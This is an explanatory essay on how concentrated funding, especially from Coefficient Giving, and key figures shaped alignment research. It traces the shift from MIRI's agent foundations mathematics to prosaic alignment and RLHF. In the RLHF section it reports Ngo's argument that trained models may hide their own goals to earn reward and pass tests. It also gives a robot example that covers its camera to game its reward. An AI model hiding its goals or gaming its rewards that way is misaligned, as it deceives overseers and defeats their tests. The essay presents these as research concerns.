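# Who sets the agenda in AI alignment research: concentrated funding and the shift from agent foundations to work on deep learning

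## What do agenda-setting, agent foundations and prosaic alignment mean?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend. It is mainly concerned with systems more capable than today's, which could do great harm by competently pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. Richard Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, calls such goals "misaligned", meaning very undesirable from a human perspective. A few people, mostly outside universities, wrote about the problem in the early 2000s. Teams at the largest AI companies now work on it.

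In the decade after 2015, most philanthropic money for AI alignment research came through one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Over the same years, the research shifted from mathematical theory about idealised reasoners to experiments on deep-learning systems, which are large neural networks that learn from data. Some participants think the money, and the people close to it, explain much of the shift. Others think researchers followed the evidence once deep learning began to succeed.

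### Alignment and research agendas

The word "alignment" has never had one fixed meaning. Paul Christiano, a theorist who has done alignment research and advised on funding it, defines it broadly in *AI alignment topics* as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Researchers also use the word more narrowly, for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. In this narrow sense, an assistant that misreads a request while trying to help is still aligned, unlike one that understands the request and quietly works against it.

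The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, broke the problem down further in its first technical plan, which is quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. MIRI asked how designers can create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can formally specify good goals, and how they can make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, given that the first version will contain mistakes.

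A research agenda is a set of problems that a group of researchers works on together, along with a method and a reason for thinking that solving the problems would help. MIRI's plan is an example. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, opens with a section headed "Why These Problems?" and then lists the problems, which include decision theory, logical uncertainty and the specification of values. The method is mathematics. MIRI's reason was that little is known about how smarter-than-human systems will work, so researchers should develop the basic concepts and theory most likely to be useful whatever the design turns out to be.

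### Agent foundations: how sure to be of unproved mathematics

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised reasoning agent should work. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI said it was renaming its existing plan "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel.

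MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is a good example of the style. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may be unsure whether it is a 7, just as they may be unsure how a hidden coin has landed. They could work out the digit by arithmetic, but no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call doubt about the digit logical uncertainty and doubt about the coin empirical uncertainty.

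Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic any statement implies every mathematical truth. So a reasoner who obeys this rule must be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. The theory's ideal reasoner therefore knows all of mathematics in advance, which no machine can do.

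Garrabrant and colleagues replaced that ideal with a market. Each mathematical sentence becomes a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The only condition they impose on the reasoner, called the logical induction criterion, is that no trader with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits against its prices using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in "polynomial time").

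The digits of π illustrate this condition. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit is a 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader can sell these shares one after another, and since about one in ten will pay out, the trader gains roughly 40 cents a share on average. If the reasoner instead prices them at 2 cents, a trader gains about 8 cents a share on average by buying. Prices must settle near 10 cents to prevent both strategies, and a reasoner that meets the condition provably learns to assign a probability of about 10%, provided the digits are hard to predict. The same condition makes the reasoner's beliefs logically consistent in the limit and leads it to trust its future beliefs over its present ones.

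The paper also contains an algorithm that meets the condition. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the result as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. An ordinary betting market would only estimate whether someone will eventually prove a sentence. But under the logical induction criterion, even a sentence that nobody can ever prove may keep a probability above zero, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to one. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nobody could run it on a useful problem, because it wastes computing resources, does not select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run.

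Supporters of agent foundations hope this work will make AI safer indirectly. A highly capable machine will have to reason about programs too complicated for it to simulate, including programs much like itself. Without a theory of good reasoning in such cases, designers cannot say whether the machine will do it reliably. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether the theory would ever apply to the machines that engineers actually build.

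### Prosaic and empirical alignment: learning from human feedback

Christiano coined the term prosaic alignment for research that assumes developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) by scaling up existing methods, such as deep learning, without any new insight into how intelligence works. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that if current techniques suffice, researchers can often test alignment proposals on today's systems.

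The two approaches disagree first about how much is known about the design of advanced AI. MIRI thought the design was largely unknown and wanted theory that would still apply if it turned out to be unexpected. Christiano thought the design might already be known, and that useful work could begin without knowing more about what powerful AI will look like.

InstructGPT, a family of language models from the AI company OpenAI, is an example of the experimental work. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, but a good continuation of a text is often not what a user wants. For example, the model may respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers addressed this problem. First, people wrote examples of good answers, from which the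 model learned. Other people then compared several answers to the same request and marked which they preferred. The researchers turned those preferences into a numerical reward and adjusted the model so that its answers earned more of it, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Empirical researchers judge a method by its test results. In this case, human judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3 did.

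That is a clear finding about a real system, and work on logical induction has produced nothing comparable. But it only covers what human judges liked on requests they were able to assess. Ngo argues in his 2022 paper that networks trained by reinforcement learning may learn to plan towards goals of their own, and may earn more reward by hiding this. Such a model would do well on the same test. Good behaviour in experiments on present systems therefore doesn't establish that far more capable systems will behave well, and alignment researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is.

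Prosaic alignment is defined by an assumption about how AGI will arrive, while empirical alignment is research done by experiment on existing machine-learning models. Most empirical work is prosaic, but a researcher may do prosaic alignment entirely on paper. Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification, for example, began as an argument on paper that if imitating a human is safe, then combining many imitators might produce something more capable and still safe. Conversely, someone may experiment on today's networks while doubting that scaling them will lead to AGI. The camps also overlap. In 2016 MIRI said that its two agendas had a fair amount in common with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early statement of the machine-learning approach.

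### The organisations and the people

The funding comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Good Ventures partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky was its executive director when it began to fund AI work.

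When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including AI, malaria, farm animals and housing (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a companion announcement, it said that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". This is the funder's own account, and in its 2016 write-up of a grant to MIRI it had noted that MIRI was writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it attention.

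MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, focusing on agent foundations. By its own account, it switched to engineering-heavy alignment work between 2017 and 2020, and later decided to put policy and communications first. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it made that decision because its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. The agent foundations team left that summer. MIRI's announcement used the phrase "parting ways", while Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

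OpenAI, founded in 2015, developed GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models. Both employ many alignment researchers and own the kind of large models that empirical work depends on. Dario Amodei was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, directed the scaling-up of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic, which he runs.

Christiano is harder to place on one side. He co-wrote several agent foundations papers before he argued for prosaic alignment, and he worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback. He and Amodei were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. Christiano still held that role in December 2021, according to his introduction on the interview programme AXRP (2021).

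### Concentrated funding is not the same as influence

Because these roles overlap, readers can easily confuse the claim that alignment research gets its money from few sources with the claim that those sources decide what the field studies.

Concentrated funding and agenda-setting can each occur without the other. A single donor could fund all ten research groups in a field, give each the same sum and let it study whatever it likes, without steering anyone's choice of problem. One expert's taste would still shape the whole field if ten donors each supplied a tenth of the money to a different group but all asked that expert which projects to fund.

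Real grantmaking comes close to both. In its 2022 Regranting Challenge, Open Philanthropy awarded $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, so that they could choose grants in areas where they knew more. Coefficient Giving now also runs funds that pool money from many donors, but it largely selects the grants itself. Twelve partners committed more than $125 million to its fund against lead poisoning. Neither example fits exactly. Open Philanthropy picked the funders who won its challenge, and any donor who lets other groups decide how to spend its money still chooses those groups.

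Agenda-setting influence is the power to affect which research agendas other people pursue. It can come from money, jobs, advice, reputation or choosing the topics for a funding call. In *AI alignment topics*, written for applicants for alignment funding, Christiano openly acknowledged, "There will naturally be a bias towards topics that I consider important." He also expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or to researchers with unusual backgrounds, so a funder's taste need not favour the mainstream. Christiano also influenced many people to whom he never gave a grant. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) treats Christiano's public essays as the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook, although Ngo now favours agent foundations and is highly critical of what followed.

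Concentrated funding makes it easier for donors to influence research, because a researcher whom one donor turns down may have no other donor to ask. Finding out how often this happened in alignment research requires looking at individual cases.

Ngo grants that Christiano's prediction came true, since companies have moved much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he denies that this vindicates the research strategy built on the prediction, because aligning a system might still require theory that engineers didn't need to build it. The success of deep learning was stronger evidence about which machines were coming than about which research would make them safe. The funders, advisers and companies at the centre of the field had to judge the research for themselves, which leaves open whether alignment research moved from agent foundations to deep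 learning because the evidence favoured the move or because a few central actors did.

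## How concentrated is the money for alignment research?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety. It expects to give more than twice as much in 2026, but its share will probably be closer to 56% because the other funders are increasing their giving faster.

AI safety includes alignment research, but also policy work, computer security and the training of new researchers. Most funders don't publish separate totals for these areas, so the figures below cover AI safety as a whole unless otherwise noted.

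### What each funder gives

The amounts are in millions of dollars. The 2026 column shows what each funder looked likely to give as of mid-2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 55.8% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.8% | 350 | 19.5% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.9% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.4% | 100 | 5.6% |
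| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.3% | 30 | 1.7% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 1.8% | 10 | 0.6% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 6 | 0.3% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **554** | | **1,793** | |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is the sum of the grants on its public list. Longview, which directs most of its money by advising wealthy donors on which grants to make, said it had directed over $60 million that year. Its 2026 figure of about $350 million is an extrapolation that doubles the increase in the running total on its website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026.

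The table's least certain figure is the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It is a guess at how much the foundation will give to AI safety. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the summer. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, stated its $100 million target in a job advertisement, and the target may include grants for other causes, such as animal welfare.

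The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes its grants and said it would give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The table uses the midpoint. Two of the small funds have published too little to separate their spending by year, so the table repeats one rough estimate for each fund in both columns. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million over three years without reporting how much it has spent, and the Long-Term Future Fund has issued no grant report since early 2024.

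### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard measure of how far a few players dominate a field. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share, so a field with a single funder scores 1, one with two equal funders scores 0.5, and one with many small funders scores close to 0.

For 2025, the four largest shares are 0.722, 0.108, 0.063 and 0.054. Their squares are 0.521, 0.012, 0.004 and 0.003, and the squares of all the smaller shares add only 0.001. The index is therefore 0.54.

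For 2026, the four largest shares are 0.558, 0.195, 0.139 and 0.056. Their squares are 0.311, 0.038, 0.019 and 0.003, and the squares of the remaining shares add 0.001, so the index is 0.37.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same value. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 funders in 2025 and will have 2.7 in 2026. If we count only the first five funders in the table, the index falls from 0.60 in 2025 to 0.40 in 2026. Including the smaller funders lowers the index slightly, but it depends mostly on the largest funder because it squares each funder's share.

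The index falls because funding from everyone except Coefficient Giving is set to grow about fivefold, from $154 million to $793 million, while Coefficient Giving's is set to grow two and a half times. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for $540 million of the others' $639 million increase, so the fall depends mostly on forecasts for those two funders. If Longview directs nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation stops at the $130 million it had already announced, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67% and the index 0.47, only a little lower than in 2025.

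Funding looks much less concentrated if we count grants instead of dollars. Coefficient Giving's public list has 226 grants for 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million. Manifund, an online platform where individuals with their own budgets make grants, made 234, averaging about $26,000. Someone who wants a few months' salary to try out an idea can ask several funders, but very few could support a team that wants to hire twenty people for three years.

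### Coefficient Giving's own totals

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the one in the public list. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025.

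The gap between $351 million and $400 million probably comes from what each total includes. The $400 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across all global catastrophic risks, so it can include policy work and grants that are only partly about AI. Using $351 million lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share to 70% and the index to 0.51. If the broader total is also higher in 2026, Coefficient Giving will give more than the table's $1 billion. Raising the 2026 figure in the same proportion, to $1.14 billion, would put its share at 59% and the index at 0.40.

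Neither total includes grants that Coefficient Giving hasn't published. It gave around $1 billion across all causes in 2025, which could include unpublished AI grants, but no public source shows how much, if any, went to them.

Funding for alignment research in the narrow sense is smaller still. Coefficient Giving's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing for a junior grantmaking post from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. If all of these grants fall within the $351 million, they make up a little over two-fifths of it, and the rest went mainly to security and building the field. The other funders publish no comparable split, so nobody can calculate Coefficient Giving's share of technical alignment funding alone.

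Grant commitments also differ from what grantees spend in a given year. Coefficient Giving recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Judging by its monthly total, Coefficient Giving seems to record each grant in full on approval. If so, its 2026 total will be higher than what grantees spend that year, and its totals for the next two years will be lower. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, would alone be about a sixth of a $1 billion annual total.

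### Funders on separate rows are not always independent

The table counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and began making its own grants in 2026. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that adopted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The funds involved are small, so these overlaps don't change the index much. Readers can start tracing them with *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund compiles from public sources, but it doesn't include unpublished grants.

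Donors' reliance on shared advice matters more. Longview's row combines the money of several donors, each of whom could in principle decline a recommendation. If the $350 million came from ten donors giving equal amounts, and we counted each separately, the 2026 index would fall from 0.37 to 0.34. But if the donors nearly always follow Longview's recommendations, it is right to count them as one row.

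Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, influenced more AI safety funding than the share that came from Good Ventures. According to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff were advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It usually advised these donors on their own giving and did not pool their money, so the grants they made on its recommendation came from their own fortunes, even though its staff had helped choose them.

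That advice sent some money to places Good Ventures would not fund. Open Philanthropy said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones that only just earned funding. One reason was that Good Ventures turned down some opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff thought were outstanding, such as conservative groups working on AI policy. So the largest donor's limits mattered even when the largest adviser disagreed with them, and a second donor could make a great difference by funding what the first would not.

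Many grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source. A group at that limit can't accept another dollar from Good Ventures until it raises roughly a dollar elsewhere. This protects the group's independence, but it also means that a small donor's decision to give or stop giving can change how much the largest donor can give.

Some people have also worked for more than one funder. Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's former technical adviser, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours (2026). He has also been a senior AI official in the US government. One shared adviser doesn't make two funders the same, and the OpenAI Foundation funds work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. But counting the two as fully independent in an index probably understates how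 much their views have in common.

### Earlier years

Records before 2024 are less complete, and the people who compiled them often disagreed. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a second large donor. In July 2023 Stephen McAleese, who has compiled estimates of AI safety funding, projected that the major funders connected with effective altruism would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Others thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending.

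The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million in 2022 and was expected to give $30–42 million in 2023. Longview expected to advise on a little over $10 million in 2023. Longview more than doubled its AI giving between 2024 and 2025, so it must have directed less than about $30 million in 2024, at most about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety, security and field-building that year.

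In 2023 alignment research was short of both grantmakers and money. That September, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote that its AI teams were badly short of staff and couldn't assess every plausible grant. She was then the only person there who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants. In July, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had reported hearing that alignment grantmakers were short of money, after years of being short of good projects.

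These two reports are compatible because the largest funder had money but too few people to give it away, while the smaller funds had more applications than they could pay for. Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn mainly funded, received about 600 applications and funded only a small fraction of them. Some of the rejected projects may have deserved money, but no one outside the fund knows how many. For a while, the largest funder's spending depended heavily on one specialist's time.

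Open Philanthropy later said it was catching up after being slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had made independent grants in the meantime. When one funder supplies most of the money, its delays slow the whole field unless someone else steps in.

Coefficient Giving now has far more staff, with about 70 working full-time on AI safety by a rough estimate that includes a share of its operations and communications staff. It has also simplified its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gets money to researchers sooner and gives each grantmaker's judgement more weight.

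The writer Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, supplied over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety before 2025. Open Philanthropy's figures allow a partial check. In October 2025 it said that philanthropic spending on climate change was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024. That implies that philanthropists spent $450–750 million on AI safety in 2024.

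The $168 million that it committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 would be only 22% to 37% of such a total. To reach half, Good Ventures would have needed to give at least another $57 million to other AI work, such as policy. That is plausible, but at the top of the range the gap is over $200 million. Either Todd's estimate was too high or the climate comparison counted funders he left out. Even the lower total, $450 million, is well above what the known funders appear to have given in 2024. If the climate comparison is right, the 2025 table probably also omits a good deal of money from foundations outside this circle, and Coefficient Giving's true share of all philanthropy for AI safety is lower than 72%.

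### New fortunes from AI companies

Several people expect AI fortunes to change these proportions soon. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Most of it would go to causes unrelated to AI, but if only 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

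Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Little of this can affect the 2026 figures. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis also says that few tech executives have ever managed to give away most of their money.

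Coefficient Giving is unsure how much money new donors will bring, or when. It gives their possible arrival as a reason to spend heavily now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. If the donors do arrive, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding will fall, though some of them may use its advice.

More donors won't necessarily make the funding more secure, since many of the fortunes behind it depend on the same industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees plainly are. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate that such a crash has a 10% chance of happening, but would have guessed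 higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less because AI safety would need money less urgently if AI progress had stalled. But company valuations could also collapse while the systems kept improving, for instance because competition drove down prices.

### Adding governments and companies

The comparison so far covers only philanthropists. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety research, which lowers Coefficient Giving's share of the total, but no one has published a reliable figure for what either spends.

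Government programmes before 2024 were small or hard to classify. The US National Science Foundation committed $10 million to AI safety research in 2023 and another $10 million in 2024, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, so treating it all as public funding would count some philanthropic money twice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose eight scientists to allocate up to £50 million each, but AI was only one of its subjects. If one of those scientists allocated the full £50 million to AI safety, it would roughly match everything Longview directed in 2025.

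In China the state is almost the only funder of alignment research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese charities must register with the state and accept its supervision, and the law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A wealthy donor trying to set up a Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving would therefore face obstacles that Moskovitz and Tuna did not.

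Company spending could lower Coefficient Giving's share much more. On the table's figures, that share would fall below half of all 2026 funding if governments and companies together spent over $207 million on AI safety, and below a quarter if they spent over $2.2 billion.

A small part of one AI company's budget could rival all of the philanthropy in the table. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $17.9 billion at an annual rate. The reported figures don't separate out safety research, and much of the computing runs Claude for customers. If 1% of the spending went to safety, that would be $179 million, and adding it to the table would reduce Coefficient Giving's 2026 share from 56% to 51%. If 5% went to safety,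 the share would be 37%, and at 10% it would be 28%. The safety percentages are assumptions, not estimates, and the calculation leaves out salaries and every other company.

Concentration is hard to measure partly because it is unclear which company work to count. Learning from human feedback made OpenAI's models follow instructions better, which served the aim of alignment and also made them easier to sell. If all such work counts as safety research, companies dominate the field. Their contribution is far smaller if the count includes only research they would not have done for commercial reasons, but that requires guessing at their motives.

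Headcounts would avoid some of these problems, but the available ones are old. By rough estimates, there were about 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016 and about 300 in September 2022. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that progress in AI had greatly increased the number of qualified people interested in safety, so the present figure must be higher. Philanthropic funders also pay to train some of the people companies then hire. Open Philanthropy has supported MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies.

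The right total depends on whose choices we want to explain. To explain what most alignment researchers work on, we have to include company spending, and Coefficient Giving may then supply well under half of the money. But researchers outside the companies can't apply for a share of Anthropic's computing budget. When the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, Abram Demski had to look for funding largely among philanthropists, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest of them.

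## How did the field move from agent foundations to work on deep learning?

When MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014, it was one of very few organisations working on alignment full-time. By 2024, when its agent foundations team left, most alignment researchers were training large neural networks, testing them or studying their internals.

### MIRI turns to mathematics, 2013–2016

Before it took the name MIRI, the institute put much of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference in December 2012, and in 2013 it ran workshops, each about a week long, where mathematicians worked together on open problems.

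MIRI chose its problems by setting aside practical difficulties. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, described the guiding question that year as what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. For instance, MIRI asked how a machine with unlimited memory and time should reason, and in several cases nobody knew the answer.

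One such case was logical uncertainty, the question of how unsure to be about, for example, a digit of π that hasn't been calculated. Another was reflective reasoning, or reasoning about oneself and machines like oneself. MIRI expected advanced AI systems to rewrite their own code or build successors, and it wanted to know how such a system could be sure the next version would keep the same goals.

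Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff wrote up a simple version in 2013. In it, a program acts only when it can prove, within some formal system of mathematics, that the action is safe. It must decide whether to build a second program that follows the same rule in the same system. The second program will do only what it can prove safe, so building it looks fine, provided the first program can rely on the principle that whatever the system proves is true.

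The first program can't prove that principle. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a system can prove a statement of the form "if the system can prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A system that could prove such statements for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The first program can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but each later successor must reason in a weaker system than the one before it. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

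MIRI's researchers also used Löb's theorem to get one of their more surprising results. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The researchers considered players that are programs able to read each other's code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise refuses. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even if their code differs in every other respect, instead of getting stuck with each unable to decide before the other does. To see why, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This argument proves "if the system can prove P, then P is true", so by Löb's theorem the system can prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

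Neural networks don't choose their outputs by searching for proofs, so neither result applies to them directly.

Logical induction, the market method that MIRI published in September 2016, made progress on both problems because the reasoner can also price sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share will pay a dollar, so traders buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so traders sell. A reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own beliefs would have no consistent answer. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to 50 cents, and that traders can't profit from the remaining gap because their strategies can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. The reasoner can therefore hold sensible beliefs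 about itself, which was very hard when reasoning by proof alone.

Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that the result gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer. MIRI had still worried that publishing it might be dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, wrote that the staff had tried "paranoidly" to rule this out, even though the work contained no practical engineering.

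### *Concrete Problems* and the case for prosaic alignment

In June 2016, three months before MIRI published logical induction, Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around takes longer. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover its camera. Its owner can't check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. While trying new techniques, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

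Any machine-learning researcher could recognise these as faults that existing systems had or might soon have. They could build a small simulated world, watch a program make one of these mistakes, and test a fix. They did not have to accept any claim about superintelligence to work on these problems, whereas MIRI's problems mattered mainly to people who already expected machines far more capable than humans.

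That November, Christiano made the wider argument in an essay on prosaic alignment. He wrote that if AGI came from known methods, it might come fairly soon, leaving less time to prepare. If aligning such a system proved impossible, a clear understanding of why would help persuade others not to build it.

According to *What just happened?*, Christiano was arguing against both people who wanted to know more about powerful AI before they started and people who thought that aligning an AGI built from known methods was probably infeasible. Ngo thinks both beliefs tempted people to build AGI themselves, either to have something to study or to replace deep learning with a safer design. He thinks Christiano was looking for a way between them. Ngo attributes the plan to replace deep learning to MIRI, though some readers of his essays doubt that MIRI ever seriously meant to build AGI.

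Yudkowsky had long expected that an AI system might go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. In 2018 Christiano also argued for expecting a more gradual rise, and in 2019 he described gradual ways in which things could go wrong. The speed matters a great deal to the experimental programme, because if abilities grow gradually, each generation of systems resembles the next and people can learn from its failures. After a sudden jump, lessons from weak systems might be of very little use. Ngo, who is critical of what the field did next, thinks events have vindicated Christiano on this point.

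Few people shared the premise at the time. Amodei wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would carry deep learning most of the way, but never released it. Ngo recalls Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, arguing in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at the company agreed except its co-founder Shane Legg. These are one participant's memories, but they suggest that the early prosaic researchers made their bet before they had the evidence that later seemed to justify it.

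### Human feedback moves from simulated robots to language models

The first well-known experiment on learning from human feedback appeared in 2017. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define in code. They showed a person pairs of short clips, asked which looked more like a backflip, and turned the answers into a reward for training the robot. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. OpenAI later turned human comparisons into a reward for InstructGPT as well.

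By about 2018 researchers had three proposals for extending the method to tasks whose results people can't judge unaided. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which combines many imitators of a human. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants that then help them judge the next system.

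Ngo's main complaint about this period is that the engineering soon diverged from the theory. Christiano's case for amplification relied on imitation, but the language-model papers also trained models for human approval because that performed better. Ngo also agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the combined imitators. Defenders can reply that nobody could test any of the three proposals until basic feedback training worked on language models, so it made sense to do the engineering first.

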